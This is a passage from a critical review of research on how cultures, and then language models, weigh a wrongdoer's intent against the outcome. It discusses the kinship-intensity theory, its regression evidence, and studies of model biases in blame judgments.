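The published numbers also appear to contain errors. Plaks and colleagues report the difference between the groups in the middle rows of the second experiment as significant at p < 0.05, but the test statistic they print corresponds to about p = 0.065. The averages imply a clearer difference than the statistic does, so the statistic may be a misprint. The average religiosity they give for South Asians must be a misprint, because it is 6.18 on a scale that ends at 6.

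American men and women also differed in a third experiment, in which about 390 people read about J.G., who wants to kill his uncle for an inheritance. Men blamed him more than women did if he was thinking about the killing but ran his uncle over without realising it (5.76 compared with 5.38). Women blamed him more than men did if he pressed the accelerator on purpose while thinking about his favourite song (4.24 compared with 3.89). Together, the two gaps come to 0.73 points, more than half of the 1.24 points that separated North Americans from South Asians in the second experiment, although the stories were different. The Chinese students were mostly men and the Canadians mostly women, so the first experiment probably understated the national difference.

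### Circumstances that don't excuse

People in East and South Asia tend to explain behaviour more by the situation, and North Americans more by the person's character. *Not That Important Why You Did It* (Park, Vepachedu and colleagues, 2025) cites Bersoff and Miller (1993), among others, for the finding that this holds even for extreme acts such as mass murder, where Chinese and Indian participants gave more weight to factors such as social pressure. Someone who sees more pressure on an offender should find it easier to excuse him, so Indians and Chinese should be more lenient than Americans, which reverses the usual scale.

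In practice, people in these societies often blame and punish offenders as much as Americans do, or more. One explanation comes from Feinberg and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Park and colleagues. Americans based blame and punishment on how far they thought the offender had acted of his own free will, while Chinese participants cared more about how much the act would disrupt social harmony. Disruption is an outcome, but a different one from harm to the victim. A deliberate insult can split a family even if it does the victim little harm, so someone who cares about harmony may have good reason to ask whether it was deliberate.

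Park and colleagues also point to harsher official punishment in collectivist countries, including more death sentences and higher incarceration rates. The United States is an obvious exception, since it is highly individualist but keeps the death penalty and imprisons an unusually large share of its population.

They propose that Asians and Asian Americans see the pressures on an offender but give them less weight when assigning blame. In one experiment, 91 European American and 76 East Asian American students rated how much blame people deserved for acts such as stealing a cousin's credit card, and then whether the person or the situation had mainly caused the act. For each point closer to "the person" on a seven-point scale, blame ratings were 0.38 points higher among European Americans and 0.23 points higher among East Asian Americans. The East Asian Americans assigned slightly more blame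 on average (5.47 compared with 5.24).

In two further experiments, participants chose prison sentences on an eleven-step scale, from no punishment to life without parole. Again, the sentences that Asians and Asian Americans chose followed their explanations less closely.

| Extra punishment per point towards "the person" | European Americans | Asians and Asian Americans |
|---|---|---|
| First sentencing experiment (264 people) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
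| Second sentencing experiment (321 people) | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The gap in the second sentencing experiment came mostly from severe crimes, such as killing someone in an argument, for which the figures were 0.61 and 0.31. The groups didn't differ significantly for mild crimes.

But people can attribute an act to the situation and still see it as intentional. A man who robs a shop because his friends pressured him intends to rob it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how far hardship or pressure reduces blame for a deliberate act than about blame for accidents.

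Participants gave their verdicts before explaining the offender's behaviour, so some may have chosen an explanation to fit their verdict. If European Americans feel a stronger need to make the two agree, the results would look the same even if both groups gave the situation equal weight when deciding blame.

Volunteers recruited on the street in Seoul and Los Angeles rated wrongdoing about equally bad, though they explained it very differently. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, read six stories to 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. On a nine-point scale where 1 meant extremely bad, the average ratings were 2.01 in Seoul and 1.98 in Los Angeles.

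Only one of the six stories produced a significant difference in how wrong people thought the act was. In it, a man hits a friend who has just injured him by accident, and people in Seoul judged the blow less wrong. They may have thought the friend deserved some anger even though he meant no harm, which would suggest they excuse accidents less. They may equally have seen the blow as a natural reaction to being hurt, which would excuse the man who hit his friend. Holbrook and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so one significant result out of six could also be due to chance.

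### Religions of thought and religions of action

Some differences appear within a single Western country. Cohen and Rozin (2001), whose work Plaks and colleagues describe, found that American Jews and American Protestants judged equally harshly a person who deliberately did something immoral, but Protestants were harsher than Jews toward a person who had immoral thoughts and never acted on them.

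The groups disagreed about whether a thought can be wrong by itself, which is also what the Yasawans had in mind after listing thoughts that God would punish. The disagreement doesn't mean that Jews give less weight to intent when they judge an act, because someone who thinks about an affair and decides against it has not attempted one.

Laurin and Plaks (2014) came closer to testing whether religion affects how people judge accidents. They compared Hindus with Protestants, classing Hinduism as mainly concerned with correct action and Protestantism as mainly concerned with faith. According to Plaks and colleagues, the two groups punished an intentional killer equally, but Hindus punished an unintentional killer significantly more than Protestants did.

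The comparison didn't include a failed attempt, so it can't show whether Hindus gave more weight to the death itself or were less willing to believe that it was an accident.

The results from Fiji also suggest that the contrast may not hold for the two religions in general. The Yasawans are Protestants, yet they gave intent the least weight of the three groups there, while the mostly Hindu and Muslim Indo-Fijians gave it the most. A Protestant upbringing may affect how people judge thoughts, but it evidently doesn't always lead them to forgive accidents. Other features of life in Yasawa or North America may matter more.

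### Students, online workers and villagers

University students and online workers represent whole nations poorly. Everyone in the South Asian sample could read the stories in English and was doing paid tasks on an American website. The Chinese students all came from one lecture in one city. Among the Canadian students, 27% described themselves as East Asian, which probably made the Canadian and Chinese samples more alike than the two countries are. The students in Park and colleagues' samples were all studying in Texas, whatever their families' origins.

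Such samples can still show that a difference persists among people with much of the same schooling and media. They are also less of a problem for studying language models than for studying cultures, since students and online workers probably resemble the people who write and rate training data more than villagers do. But they can't show how common a way of judging is in India or China. Random samples like those from Detroit, Yokohama and Kanazawa are better for that.

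The evidence doesn't settle whether large societies differ less than small ones. Intent affected Yasawans' ratings a little under half as much as it affected North Americans', and it affected South Asians' ratings of Alex about half as much, so the second gap was proportionally nearly as large as the first. This comparison is rough because the Fijian stories contrasted malice with innocence, while Alex always wanted his victim dead.

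The comparisons between large societies show no clear case of a group whose judgments hardly depended on intent, as was true of Yasawans in the ten-society experiment. Even the South Asian participants blamed Alex 0.89 points less when neither kind of intent was prominent, a statistically significant drop. None of these comparisons gave Chinese, Indian or Japanese participants a matched set of innocent accidents and failed attempts and also asked whether they believed the accidents were really accidents. For now, the Indo-Fijian sample is the closest thing to a test of a large Asian tradition with the full set of stories.

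## Statistical tests of why societies differ

Curtin and colleagues think that people give intent less weight in societies with higher kinship intensity, meaning that dense family ties organise more of life. In these societies, two people who deal with each other usually also deal with many of the same people, because they belong to the same clan, live among the same relatives or have married into the same families. They may have nobody else in common in a society where kinship intensity is low.

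### When it pays to ask what someone meant

In the first part of the theory, people choosing a partner can judge him by external information, such as his relatives, his obligations and the local rules, or by internal information, such as what he seems to intend. Curtin and colleagues assume that external information takes almost no extra effort to get, because everyone has to learn it anyway to get by. Working out intentions takes attention every time, unless practice in childhood has made it automatic. People should therefore do it only if it helps them choose noticeably better partners.

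Whether considering intentions is worth the effort can differ between societies. As a made-up example, suppose a reliable partner is worth 100 points and working out intentions takes 5 points' worth of effort. In a village where everyone's relatives are watching, people who know only the family ties and local rules find a reliable partner 90% of the time. Considering intentions raises this to 92%, a gain of 2 points, which is less than the effort it takes. In a city of strangers, considering intentions might raise the rate from 60% to 80%, a gain of 20 points.

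The village starts at 90% because dense social ties control behaviour as well as predict it. Curtin and colleagues argue that even a man inclined to steal will probably be a trustworthy partner if he and the other person depend on the same network.

But people also care about intent when they have no choice of partner. Someone whose cousin has injured him can't easily replace the cousin, and still needs to know whether it will happen again. One possible answer, from Kupfer and colleagues, is that people who can't leave a partner can try to control him by punishment, and punishing every harm may deter him well enough without anyone working out what he intended.

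The theory also requires that considering intent takes effort even when a story states it, as half of the first set of stories used in the ten societies did. Kupfer and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that people who judge accidents more harshly while doing a second mental task can still recognise which harms were accidental, so part of the effort seems to lie in using the information rather than finding it.

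### A death between clans

The second part of the theory, which draws on Posner's *A Theory of Primitive Society* (1980), is about keeping the peace. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans agree that he caused the death, but his clan is certain it was an accident, while the dead man's clan is certain he killed on purpose because he wanted the victim's wife. Everyone nearby is allied with one clan or the other, so there is no neutral person to judge whether he meant to do it.

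If custom demanded 5 cattle for an accident and 25 for a murder (again, made-up numbers), the killer's clan would offer 5 and the victim's clan would demand 25. Further argument wouldn't help much, because they disagree about what the killer intended and each suspects the other of lying. A rule of 15 cattle for any killing makes his intent irrelevant to the payment. Each clan ends up 10 cattle worse off than it thinks is fair, but both could easily lose more in a feud.

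The rule of ignoring intent works best if everyone expects it, because arguing about motives then breaks a norm. Curtin and colleagues accept that ignoring intent can also cause conflict, for example over an accident or a harm done for a greater good. The clans can still argue about who caused the death, and a murderer's clan pays less than it would if everyone could agree on his motives.

Two findings make the standoff believable. Curtin and colleagues cite Schulz and colleagues (2019), who found that people from societies with intensive kinship are more willing to lie in court for a friend, which makes testimony about motives less useful. But the clans may also believe their own accounts. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Staples and Plaks (2024) in which people attributed more intention to wrongdoers from another political or racial group than to wrongdoers from their own, though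 they had the same information about both.

The clan argument doesn't fit every case of strict liability. In the Yi case described earlier, the killer and the victim's father belonged to the same clan, and there is no sign that anyone disputed that the death was an accident. The clansmen still decided that the killer must die.

The theory also explains public rules better than private judgments. Participants in the ten-society experiment judged invented strangers, and no feud depended on their answers. The theory can explain those answers only with the added assumption that people who live under such rules become used to ignoring intent.

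The last part of the theory is that intensive kinship may make people distinguish more sharply between their own group and everyone else, so that they consider the intentions of relatives but not those of strangers. If this were the whole explanation, people in tight-knit societies would judge a cousin's accident much as Americans do. Curtin and colleagues say that their data can't test this prediction, because the ten-society experiment didn't vary how closely the person judging was related to the wrongdoer.

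### How the regression worked

To measure kinship intensity, Curtin and colleagues surveyed one ethnographer from each of the ten sites, without revealing the purpose of the study. The survey asked about practices such as cousin marriage, polygamy, where couples live after marrying, and whether clans exist or kin groups own land together. Three coders, who also worked blind, scored nine practices from 0 (loose kinship) to 1 (intensive kinship), and each society's score was the average. The coders agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

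The researchers then combined the ratings of badness, punishment and reputation into one severity score. They tested whether the gap in severity between high-intent and low-intent acts shrinks as kinship intensity rises. The table gives this gap in standard deviations of that score. The last two columns show the gap the regression predicts for societies one standard deviation below and above the average kinship intensity.

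| Offence | Change in the gap per standard deviation of kinship intensity (95% interval) | Gap with looser kinship | Gap with more intensive kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | −0.53 (−0.68 to −0.38) | 1.47 | 0.41 |
| Hitting someone | −0.30 (−0.45 to −0.15) | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| Poisoning | −0.22 (−0.35 to −0.09) | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Food taboo | −0.11 (−0.26 to 0.05) | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Across all four offences, the change was −0.30 (−0.39 to −0.22). The results therefore support the theory's main prediction for theft, hitting and poisoning. The taboo result is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

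People in societies with more intensive kinship judge deliberate and accidental hitting more similarly because they are harsher on accidents. Each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity went with ratings 0.33 harsher for low-intent blows, but only 0.04 harsher for high-intent ones. The main regression doesn't use participants' answers about whether the man acted on purpose, so it can't show whether they gave intent little weight or doubted that the blow was an accident.

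Curtin and colleagues also found that excuses for hitting someone reduced condemnation less where kinship was more intensive (−0.28, interval −0.39 to −0.17). They take this as further evidence that people there think less about mental states. However, the analysis covers only the 147 people who had judged a blow struck without an excuse, and the other cases those people judged were self-defence and necessity. It therefore seems to leave out the man who misread a play fight and the man with a mental illness, whose excuses depend most on what was in their minds.

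### How much ten societies can show

The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. The regression uses 1,279 judgments but only ten kinship scores. The main model allows some societies to be harsher than others overall, but it doesn't allow the effect of intent to differ between them for reasons unrelated to kinship. If Yasawans neglect intent because of their opacity norm, for example, the model counts every Yasawan's answers as further evidence about kinship.

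For low-intent theft, where the model does allow for differences between societies, the interval for the effect of kinship intensity runs from 0.02 to 0.72, more than twice as wide as the interval for the theft gap. As a rough check, a relationship estimated from only ten data points would need a correlation stronger than 0.9 to be as precise as the combined result.

The four societies whose gaps Curtin and colleagues report in the text don't suggest such a close fit.

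| Society | Kinship intensity | Gap between high-intent and low-intent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Storozhnitsa | Among the two lowest | 1.80 |
| Los Angeles | Among the two lowest | 1.35 |
| Sursurunga | Among the two highest | 0.85 |
| Yasawa | Among the two highest | 0.08 |

Curtin and colleagues write that both the Yasawans and the Sursurunga judged high-intent and low-intent acts "similarly harshly". This is true of the Yasawans, but the Sursurunga gap is larger than the regression's average of about 0.65 and closer to the gap in Los Angeles than to the one in Yasawa. The Himba and the Hadza show the opposite mismatch between kinship and the effect of intent. They have less intensive kinship than the Yasawans or the Sursurunga, yet intent made little or no difference to their judgments of poisoning and theft.

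The relationship could still be real. With ten societies, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to pass the usual threshold for significance. Curtin and colleagues put their data and code online, so anyone can rerun the model with a separate effect of intent for each society. They showed that leaving out Los Angeles barely changes the result, but that version still includes Storozhnitsa, which has similarly loose kinship and an even larger gap. Leaving out both would show whether the pattern holds among the eight small-scale societies or mainly reflects a difference between them and the two Western sites.

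The experiments in Fiji also fit the theory poorly. Indo-Fijians depend heavily on their families but gave intent more weight than North Americans did. This doesn't directly refute the theory, because Curtin and colleagues didn't score Indo-Fijian kinship, and a people can rely on relatives without having clans or marrying cousins. But another of McNamara's studies, which Curtin and colleagues cite, found that indigenous Fijians were less likely than either Indo-Fijians or North Americans to use a person's false belief to predict his behaviour. These differences match the opacity norm more closely than they do dependence on family.

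Curtin and colleagues preregistered their hypothesis, recording it publicly in advance to guard against fitting a theory to the results. But they had already done some preliminary analysis, because the project began as coursework. After preregistering, they reanalysed the data with newly coded kinship scores. In an earlier draft, they wrote that they had preregistered a "positive" relationship between kinship intensity and the use of mental states, which contradicts their theory. They wrote "negative" in the accepted manuscript, so "positive" was probably a slip.

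The draft's abstract also said kinship intensity could explain "some of" the variation between societies, whereas the published abstract says "a substantial portion". The coefficients above show how steeply the effect of intent falls as kinship intensifies, not how much of the variation kinship explains.

### The same test on ethnographic records

Curtin and colleagues also tested the theory on the 38 societies they had rated for strict liability. Kinship intensity one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.4 times the odds of strict liability, with an interval of 0.66 to 3.2. The presence of clans, which relates more closely to the dispute argument, was associated with 4.55 times the odds, with an even wider interval of 0.83 to 35.

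These results are compatible with a large effect, no effect or a modest effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Curtin and colleagues say that the lack of significant findings "does little to diminish the theory". That is fair, because the sample was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. But the test could hardly have counted against the theory, so it also provides little support for it. The gaps in the records are larger where kinship is looser, which may also bias the test.

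### Other explanations

**Relational mobility** is how freely people can choose and leave their partners. It would produce the same result as the partner-choice part of the kinship theory, but the cause would be the freedom to choose rather than the family. This freedom usually goes with weak family ties, but not always. A worker in a closed company town may have no relatives nearby and still be unable to avoid his colleagues, while people with strong family ties may be free to choose whom they trade with.

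Kupfer and colleagues cite reports of people manipulating kinship ties for personal or political advantage, which suggests that intentions can matter even in kin-based societies. They also cite Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, who discuss whether a deserter was a coward before punishing him. This example suggests that people consider motives when they need to know whether someone will fail them again.

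**Material insecurity** might make people less willing to excuse accidents. Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that scarcity makes people condemn wrongdoing more. The same loss also harms a poor family more, so a family that loses its only goat may be quicker to see carelessness or malice in the man who let it escape.

Curtin and colleagues tried to rule out hardship as the explanation with an index of floods, earthquakes, cyclones and droughts within 50 kilometres of each site, and reported that the kinship result held. But earthquake risk is a poor measure of whether people have enough to eat. With only ten societies, a regression also can't reliably separate two causes that both vary between societies. Hardship could also be one reason people keep strong kin ties.

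**Schooling** is another possible explanation, but Curtin and colleagues argue against it. They say the Yasawans and the Sursurunga pay less attention to intent than the Hadza and the Himba, despite having more schooling. Yasawans most commonly have 9 years and the Sursurunga 6, while the Hadza and the Himba rarely have more than 2 or 3. The Yasawans are a good counterexample to the idea that schooling makes people consider intent, but the Sursurunga are not, because their gap is 0.85 and the Himba show no significant overall effect.

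**Impartial courts** could matter because the clans in the earlier example, if they both trusted a judge, could let the payment depend on what the killer meant. The Enga of Papua New Guinea may illustrate this. Their village courts ignore intent for first offences, while the state's courts hear arguments about it. On this view, intent counts for less in many small societies because they lack a neutral judge, and clans matter mainly because they make one hard to find.

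But courts don't always examine what an individual was thinking. English law judges a learner driver by the standard of a qualified one. Kupfer and colleagues report that legal systems require proof of a guilty mind more often when the penalty is severe than for minor offences, where collecting that evidence may cost more than the case is worth.

The clan argument implies the reverse, because a killing is more likely than a broken pot to start a feud and so gives people the strongest reason to avoid arguing about motives. About three-quarters of the strict-liability cases that Curtin and colleagues found concerned deaths, though their search terms may partly explain this. A better test would compare serious and trivial harms in the same society, both where people have a court they trust and where they don't.

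**The medieval Church** may have loosened kinship ties in Western Europe. According to the earlier draft, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church began in the early centuries CE to ban many practices that had supported Europe's kin groups. By about 1500, independent households of married couples and their children were established in many regions. Historians still debate the cause. If the Church did weaken kinship, this would add an earlier step to Curtin and colleagues' explanation rather than compete with it.

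The Church could also have influenced judgments more directly, through what it taught about sin. The Yasawans, who are Protestant, are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The Western legal focus on a guilty mind also began to develop in the Middle Ages, so legal and family changes overlapped. Curtin and colleagues suggest comparing regions within Italy, where kinship intensity varies but national law and the main religion are the same. Southern Italy is also poorer than the north, so researchers would need to account for insecurity.

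### A cost-benefit account

Kupfer and colleagues combine most of these explanations into one. They propose that people everywhere have the same flexible ability to consider mental states, and use it when they expect the benefits to exceed the mental effort and social risks. The benefits depend on what a judgment is for. Someone choosing a partner needs to know what that partner is like, while someone trying to deter harm may need to know only who caused it. People protecting their reputations will judge as their audience prefers, carefully if it values fairness and harshly if it values loyalty.

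This account fits a wide range of findings, but it can be hard to test because its parts sometimes make opposite predictions. Kupfer and colleagues expect people to look harder for excuses when a relative does wrong, because the relationship is valuable. They also expect people to consider intentions less where kinship is dense. But in a village with dense kinship, many wrongdoers are relatives, and Kupfer and colleagues don't specify which effect should be stronger, so either result could fit their account. To make a firm prediction, researchers would have to estimate the benefits and drawbacks before seeing the judgments.

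The narrower explanations are easier to tell apart. The table shows what each predicts if it is the main cause and everything else stays the same.

| Comparison | Kinship intensity | Relational mobility | Impartial courts | Material insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants who keep their family obligations but choose their partners freely, compared with relatives at home | Little difference | Migrants consider intent more | No difference | No difference |
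| A village before and after it gains a court that people trust | Little change | No change | Intent matters more afterwards | No change |
| The same village in good and bad harvest years | No change | No change | No change | Accidents seem worse in bad years |
| Mobile foragers with loose kinship, compared with farming clans, where neither has courts | Foragers consider intent more | Foragers consider intent more if they can change camps | No difference | Depends on who is short of food |

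The ten-society experiment offers weak evidence on only the last comparison. The Hadza live in mobile camps and have less intensive kinship than the Yasawans, so Curtin and colleagues' theory predicts that the Hadza give intent much more weight. Their judgments of theft and poisoning show little sign of this, although the samples were small.

Any of these comparisons would need stories about relatives as well as strangers. They would also need stories about failed attempts to cause harm, and questions about what participants think the wrongdoer meant to do. Without these, researchers couldn't tell whether a bad harvest makes a villager give intent less weight or makes him suspect that his neighbour let the goat escape on purpose.

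## Tests of how language models weigh intent and outcome

The explanations in the previous section apply to people, who have relatives to protect, partners to choose and harvests to lose. A language model has none of these, so any weight it gives to intent must come from its training or its prompt. Researchers have tested how models respond to ignorance, known side effects and a change of language, but no published study appears to have given models the stories that Barrett and colleagues or McNamara and colleagues used in their fieldwork.

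### Four routes into a model

The first route is pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. If most writers in the collection follow "he thought the bag was his" with forgiveness, the base model will tend to do the same.

The second route is fine-tuning, in which the developer further trains the base model on example answers and people's ratings of its replies. Raters who think the man with the wrong bag deserves sympathy will prefer replies that show it. The third is written rules. Training a model to follow a rule against condemning people without knowing their circumstances would make it more lenient towards accidents, even if the people who wrote the rule never thought about cultural differences. The last is the prompt. A model may judge the same story differently in another language, or when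 told to answer as a person from a particular country.

Most evidence of cultural skew in language models is only indirectly relevant to how they weigh intent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models show a systematic Western bias in moral judgment and reproduce the dominant norms of their training text. Some of the studies behind this conclusion used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Nobody in those dilemmas causes harm by accident, so Western answers to them don't show how much weight a model gives intent.

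A quirk in how people judge intent provides more direct evidence about the routes. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company approves a plan that he knows will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and he doesn't care about the effect in either. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of people in a Manhattan park said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave open models 80 stories of this kind, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each side effect was. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

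| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The gap was 3.15 points for people, based on only 22 participants who read 20 of the stories. In the toy formula from the first section, this effect makes harm add to blame twice, directly and by raising judged intent. A fine-tuned model could therefore weigh intent heavily and still judge harshly when the outcome is bad.

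Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, but the base models may have seemed unbiased only because they were poor at the task. Their average ratings were between about 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of story, as we would expect if the question had little effect on their answers. All the stories concerned side effects that the agent foresaw, so the results can't show whether a base model would distinguish a murder from a fatal accident.

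The researchers also ran each story through the base model up to a chosen layer, copied the result into the fine-tuned model and let that model finish. At the best layer, the gap fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the smaller Gemma. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a few middle and late layers encode the bias. But the copied result replaces everything the fine-tuned model had computed up to that point, so the swap doesn't show that a single layer is responsible. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of example answers, or show whether raters in another country would have produced a different gap.

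### What averaging does to a minority's judgments

Suppose 90% of the judgments a model learns from come from people whose mitigation is 80%, and the other 10% from people whose mitigation is 20%. The average is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, which is 6 percentage points below the majority's figure and 54 above the minority's.

The average blame scores give the same figure. If both groups give a theft 5 points, but the majority gives a mistake 1 point and the minority gives it 4, the averages are 5 for the theft and 1.3 for the mistake. Mitigation is then (5 − 1.3) / 5, or 74%.

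A model would learn the average if its training rewarded it for predicting the mean score. A model that reproduced the whole spread of answers would instead give the minority's verdict one time in ten. If raters chose between a forgiving reply and a harsh one, 90% would prefer the forgiving one, so a model trained to produce whatever raters prefer could end up forgiving the man every time. Its mitigation would then be 80%, and the minority's judgments would have no visible effect.

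An early experiment suggests that a model can give the same answer every time. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, a 2023 study, gave GPT-3.5 the chairman story more than a thousand times. GPT-3.5 assigned him the highest possible blame in all 520 runs of the harmful version. Newer models can also vary little in their answers. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found that individual models often gave their most common answer in more than half of trials.

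Averaging also hides why the minority is harsh. If those people doubt that the man made a mistake, a model trained on their verdicts but not their reasons may learn to punish honest mistakes. The same people would excuse him if they had proof that the mistake was real.

### Ignorance as an excuse

Hosseini and colleagues came closest to testing a mistake of fact. They adapted stories in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has damaged his health by heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In one version he knew the risk to his kidneys. In another he didn't know but could easily have found out, and in a third he didn't know and couldn't easily have found out. The researchers tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, and tested each configuration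 in ten separate sessions per condition.

In the original study by Chan and colleagues, people gave nearly the same ratings of responsibility and fault in all three versions. On every question, almost every model configuration was more sensitive than people were to what the patient could have known. Models assigned much less responsibility and fault when he had no access to the information, and gave similarly low ratings when he had received false advice.

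The models made little distinction, though, between a patient who knew and one who could easily have found out. They excused ignorance only when the patient could hardly have avoided it. If the man who took the wrong bag could have checked the label, a model that followed the same pattern might blame him almost as much as a thief.

In Cushman's 2008 experiments, a wrongdoer's beliefs affected wrongness ratings more than his desires or the outcome did, so the kidney stories don't show that people generally disregard what a wrongdoer knew. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless cite Cushman's paper for the claim that people often rely on intuition rather than reasoning about what someone knew. The kidney stories may be unusual because the patient harmed himself, or because the risks of heavy drinking are so well known that people may not have believed he was unaware of them. The researchers didn't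 ask how much the patient knew, so the gap between people and models could come from different beliefs about him as well as from weighing the same factors differently.

Answers also depended on how the question was worded. In a related set of stories, people and models rated the patient almost equally responsible for his behaviour, on average (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale), but models were much less willing than people to say it was his own fault that he didn't get the kidney. People gave the kidney to the other patient 67.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for models with extended reasoning and 24.7% for those without it. Most models chose to decide at random instead. A model can therefore agree with people about responsibility but disagree about what should follow from it, much as the Malagasy villagers treated replacing a bucket as a separate matter from being angry about it.

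### Intention inside the model

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. Each question asked how much responsibility or blame someone deserved (none, low, medium or high). In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks the one where he knows people are working, and the strike injures them. The general didn't know they were there.

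The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the human label 58% of the time. It did better at ranking the people in a story by how much responsibility or blame they deserved, with an average correlation of 0.63. The labels came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer, so disagreement between the experts doesn't explain the models' mismatches. But two experts can't represent Chinese or English speakers, and psychologists may be more likely than other people to judge in line with theories of blame.

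The researchers then examined the internal activations of five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these activations whether the person in the story had acted intentionally. In the larger models, the probe was right nearly 90% of the time. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with intention, the models tended to assign more blame, and when they pushed the other way, the models tended to assign less. Intention and obligation had the most consistent effects, passing the researchers' test at two of the middle-to-late layers in all five models.

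This is good evidence that intention affects the models' verdicts and not only their explanations. But Yu and colleagues define intention as acting deliberately, whatever outcome the person had in mind. By that definition, a man who picks up the wrong bag by mistake acts as intentionally as a thief. The two men differ in foreknowledge, which had less consistent effects. It significantly changed judgments of both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only judgments of responsibility in the Qwen models. Foreknowledge also covered what a person should have foreseen, so it combines knowing about a harm with being careless.

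All of these stories end badly, so they can't show how much the harm itself adds to blame. The kidney stories have the same limitation. Without stories about failed attempts, neither study can tell whether a model is in doubt or gives intent little weight.

Earlier studies contain parts of the necessary test. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and found that newer models agreed with people more than older ones did. It also coded whether the person in the story knew they were breaking a norm. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) asked separately whether an act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The two models it tested, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, agreed with each other much less about intent (correlation 0.30) than about permissibility (0.63). *SimpleToM*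 (2024) reported a gap between models' ability to infer what a person is unaware of and their ability to apply that inference. The models in these studies are now several generations old, but the results are a good reason to ask models about intent separately instead of inferring their view of it from their verdict.

Carelessness and necessity have received less attention. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that some models, like people without legal training, judge negligence more by what others normally do than by what precautions would cost. Normal precautions differ between a village and a city, so a model that learned them mostly from American text might disagree with a Fijian about what counts as careless. *CORDA* (2026) told models which moral principle to put first in dilemmas about causing harm to prevent a greater one. Models followed the instruction more readily when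 the harm was indirect, as in pulling a lever, than when it was more direct, as in a transplant dilemma. That could make them harsher on a man who hits someone to reach a fire than on one who takes a bag to save a child, even if both prevent equally serious harm.

### Leniency and who was harmed

Models are often more lenient than people, which can make them appear to give intent more weight. Suppose a model has the same weights as the intent-minded observer from the first section but scores every act one point lower. Its score for the mistake falls from 1 to 0 and its score for the theft from 5 to 4, so mitigation rises from 80% to 100% even though the weight on intent is unchanged. The same reduction would raise an outcome-minded model's mitigation from 20% to 25%, again without changing its weight on intent.

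Much of the evidence of leniency comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11,270 of these posts. The models cleared the writer in between 75% and 96% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues rewrote each post in four versions that differed only in the genders of the writer and the other person. Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that the model would blame the writer by 2.7 to 9.2. The writer's gender had a smaller effect, with models blaming female writers somewhat less.

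Translation can distort comparisons between languages. An English story that calls the victim "she" may no longer reveal the victim's gender in Fijian, whose pronouns don't show it. If a model then blames the wrongdoer less, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model weighs harm or intent differently in Fijian.

### Changing the language

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested separately how a model's verdicts change with the language of a story and the language in which the model reasons about it. They took 847 English dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models judged every dilemma in all four combinations of story and reasoning language, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of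 guilty verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the story language.

In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The same model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. The overall results give little support to reading this as a move towards Chinese family values. Most models became more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, which generally took them further from the answers in the Chinese collection. They were already too lenient by that standard, since those answers condemned the writer in 50% of the collection's dilemmas, compared with an average of 29.7% for the models.

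That 50% comes from the collection's labels for the right choice and from how Li and colleagues selected and reworded the dilemmas, so it doesn't measure how harsh Chinese people are. The reasoning instruction also included a persona, such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which may explain some of the 7.2-point shift. Li and colleagues tried to check this with a separate control experiment. Their figures cover all kinds of wrongdoing, so they can't show whether models excuse accidents more readily in either language.

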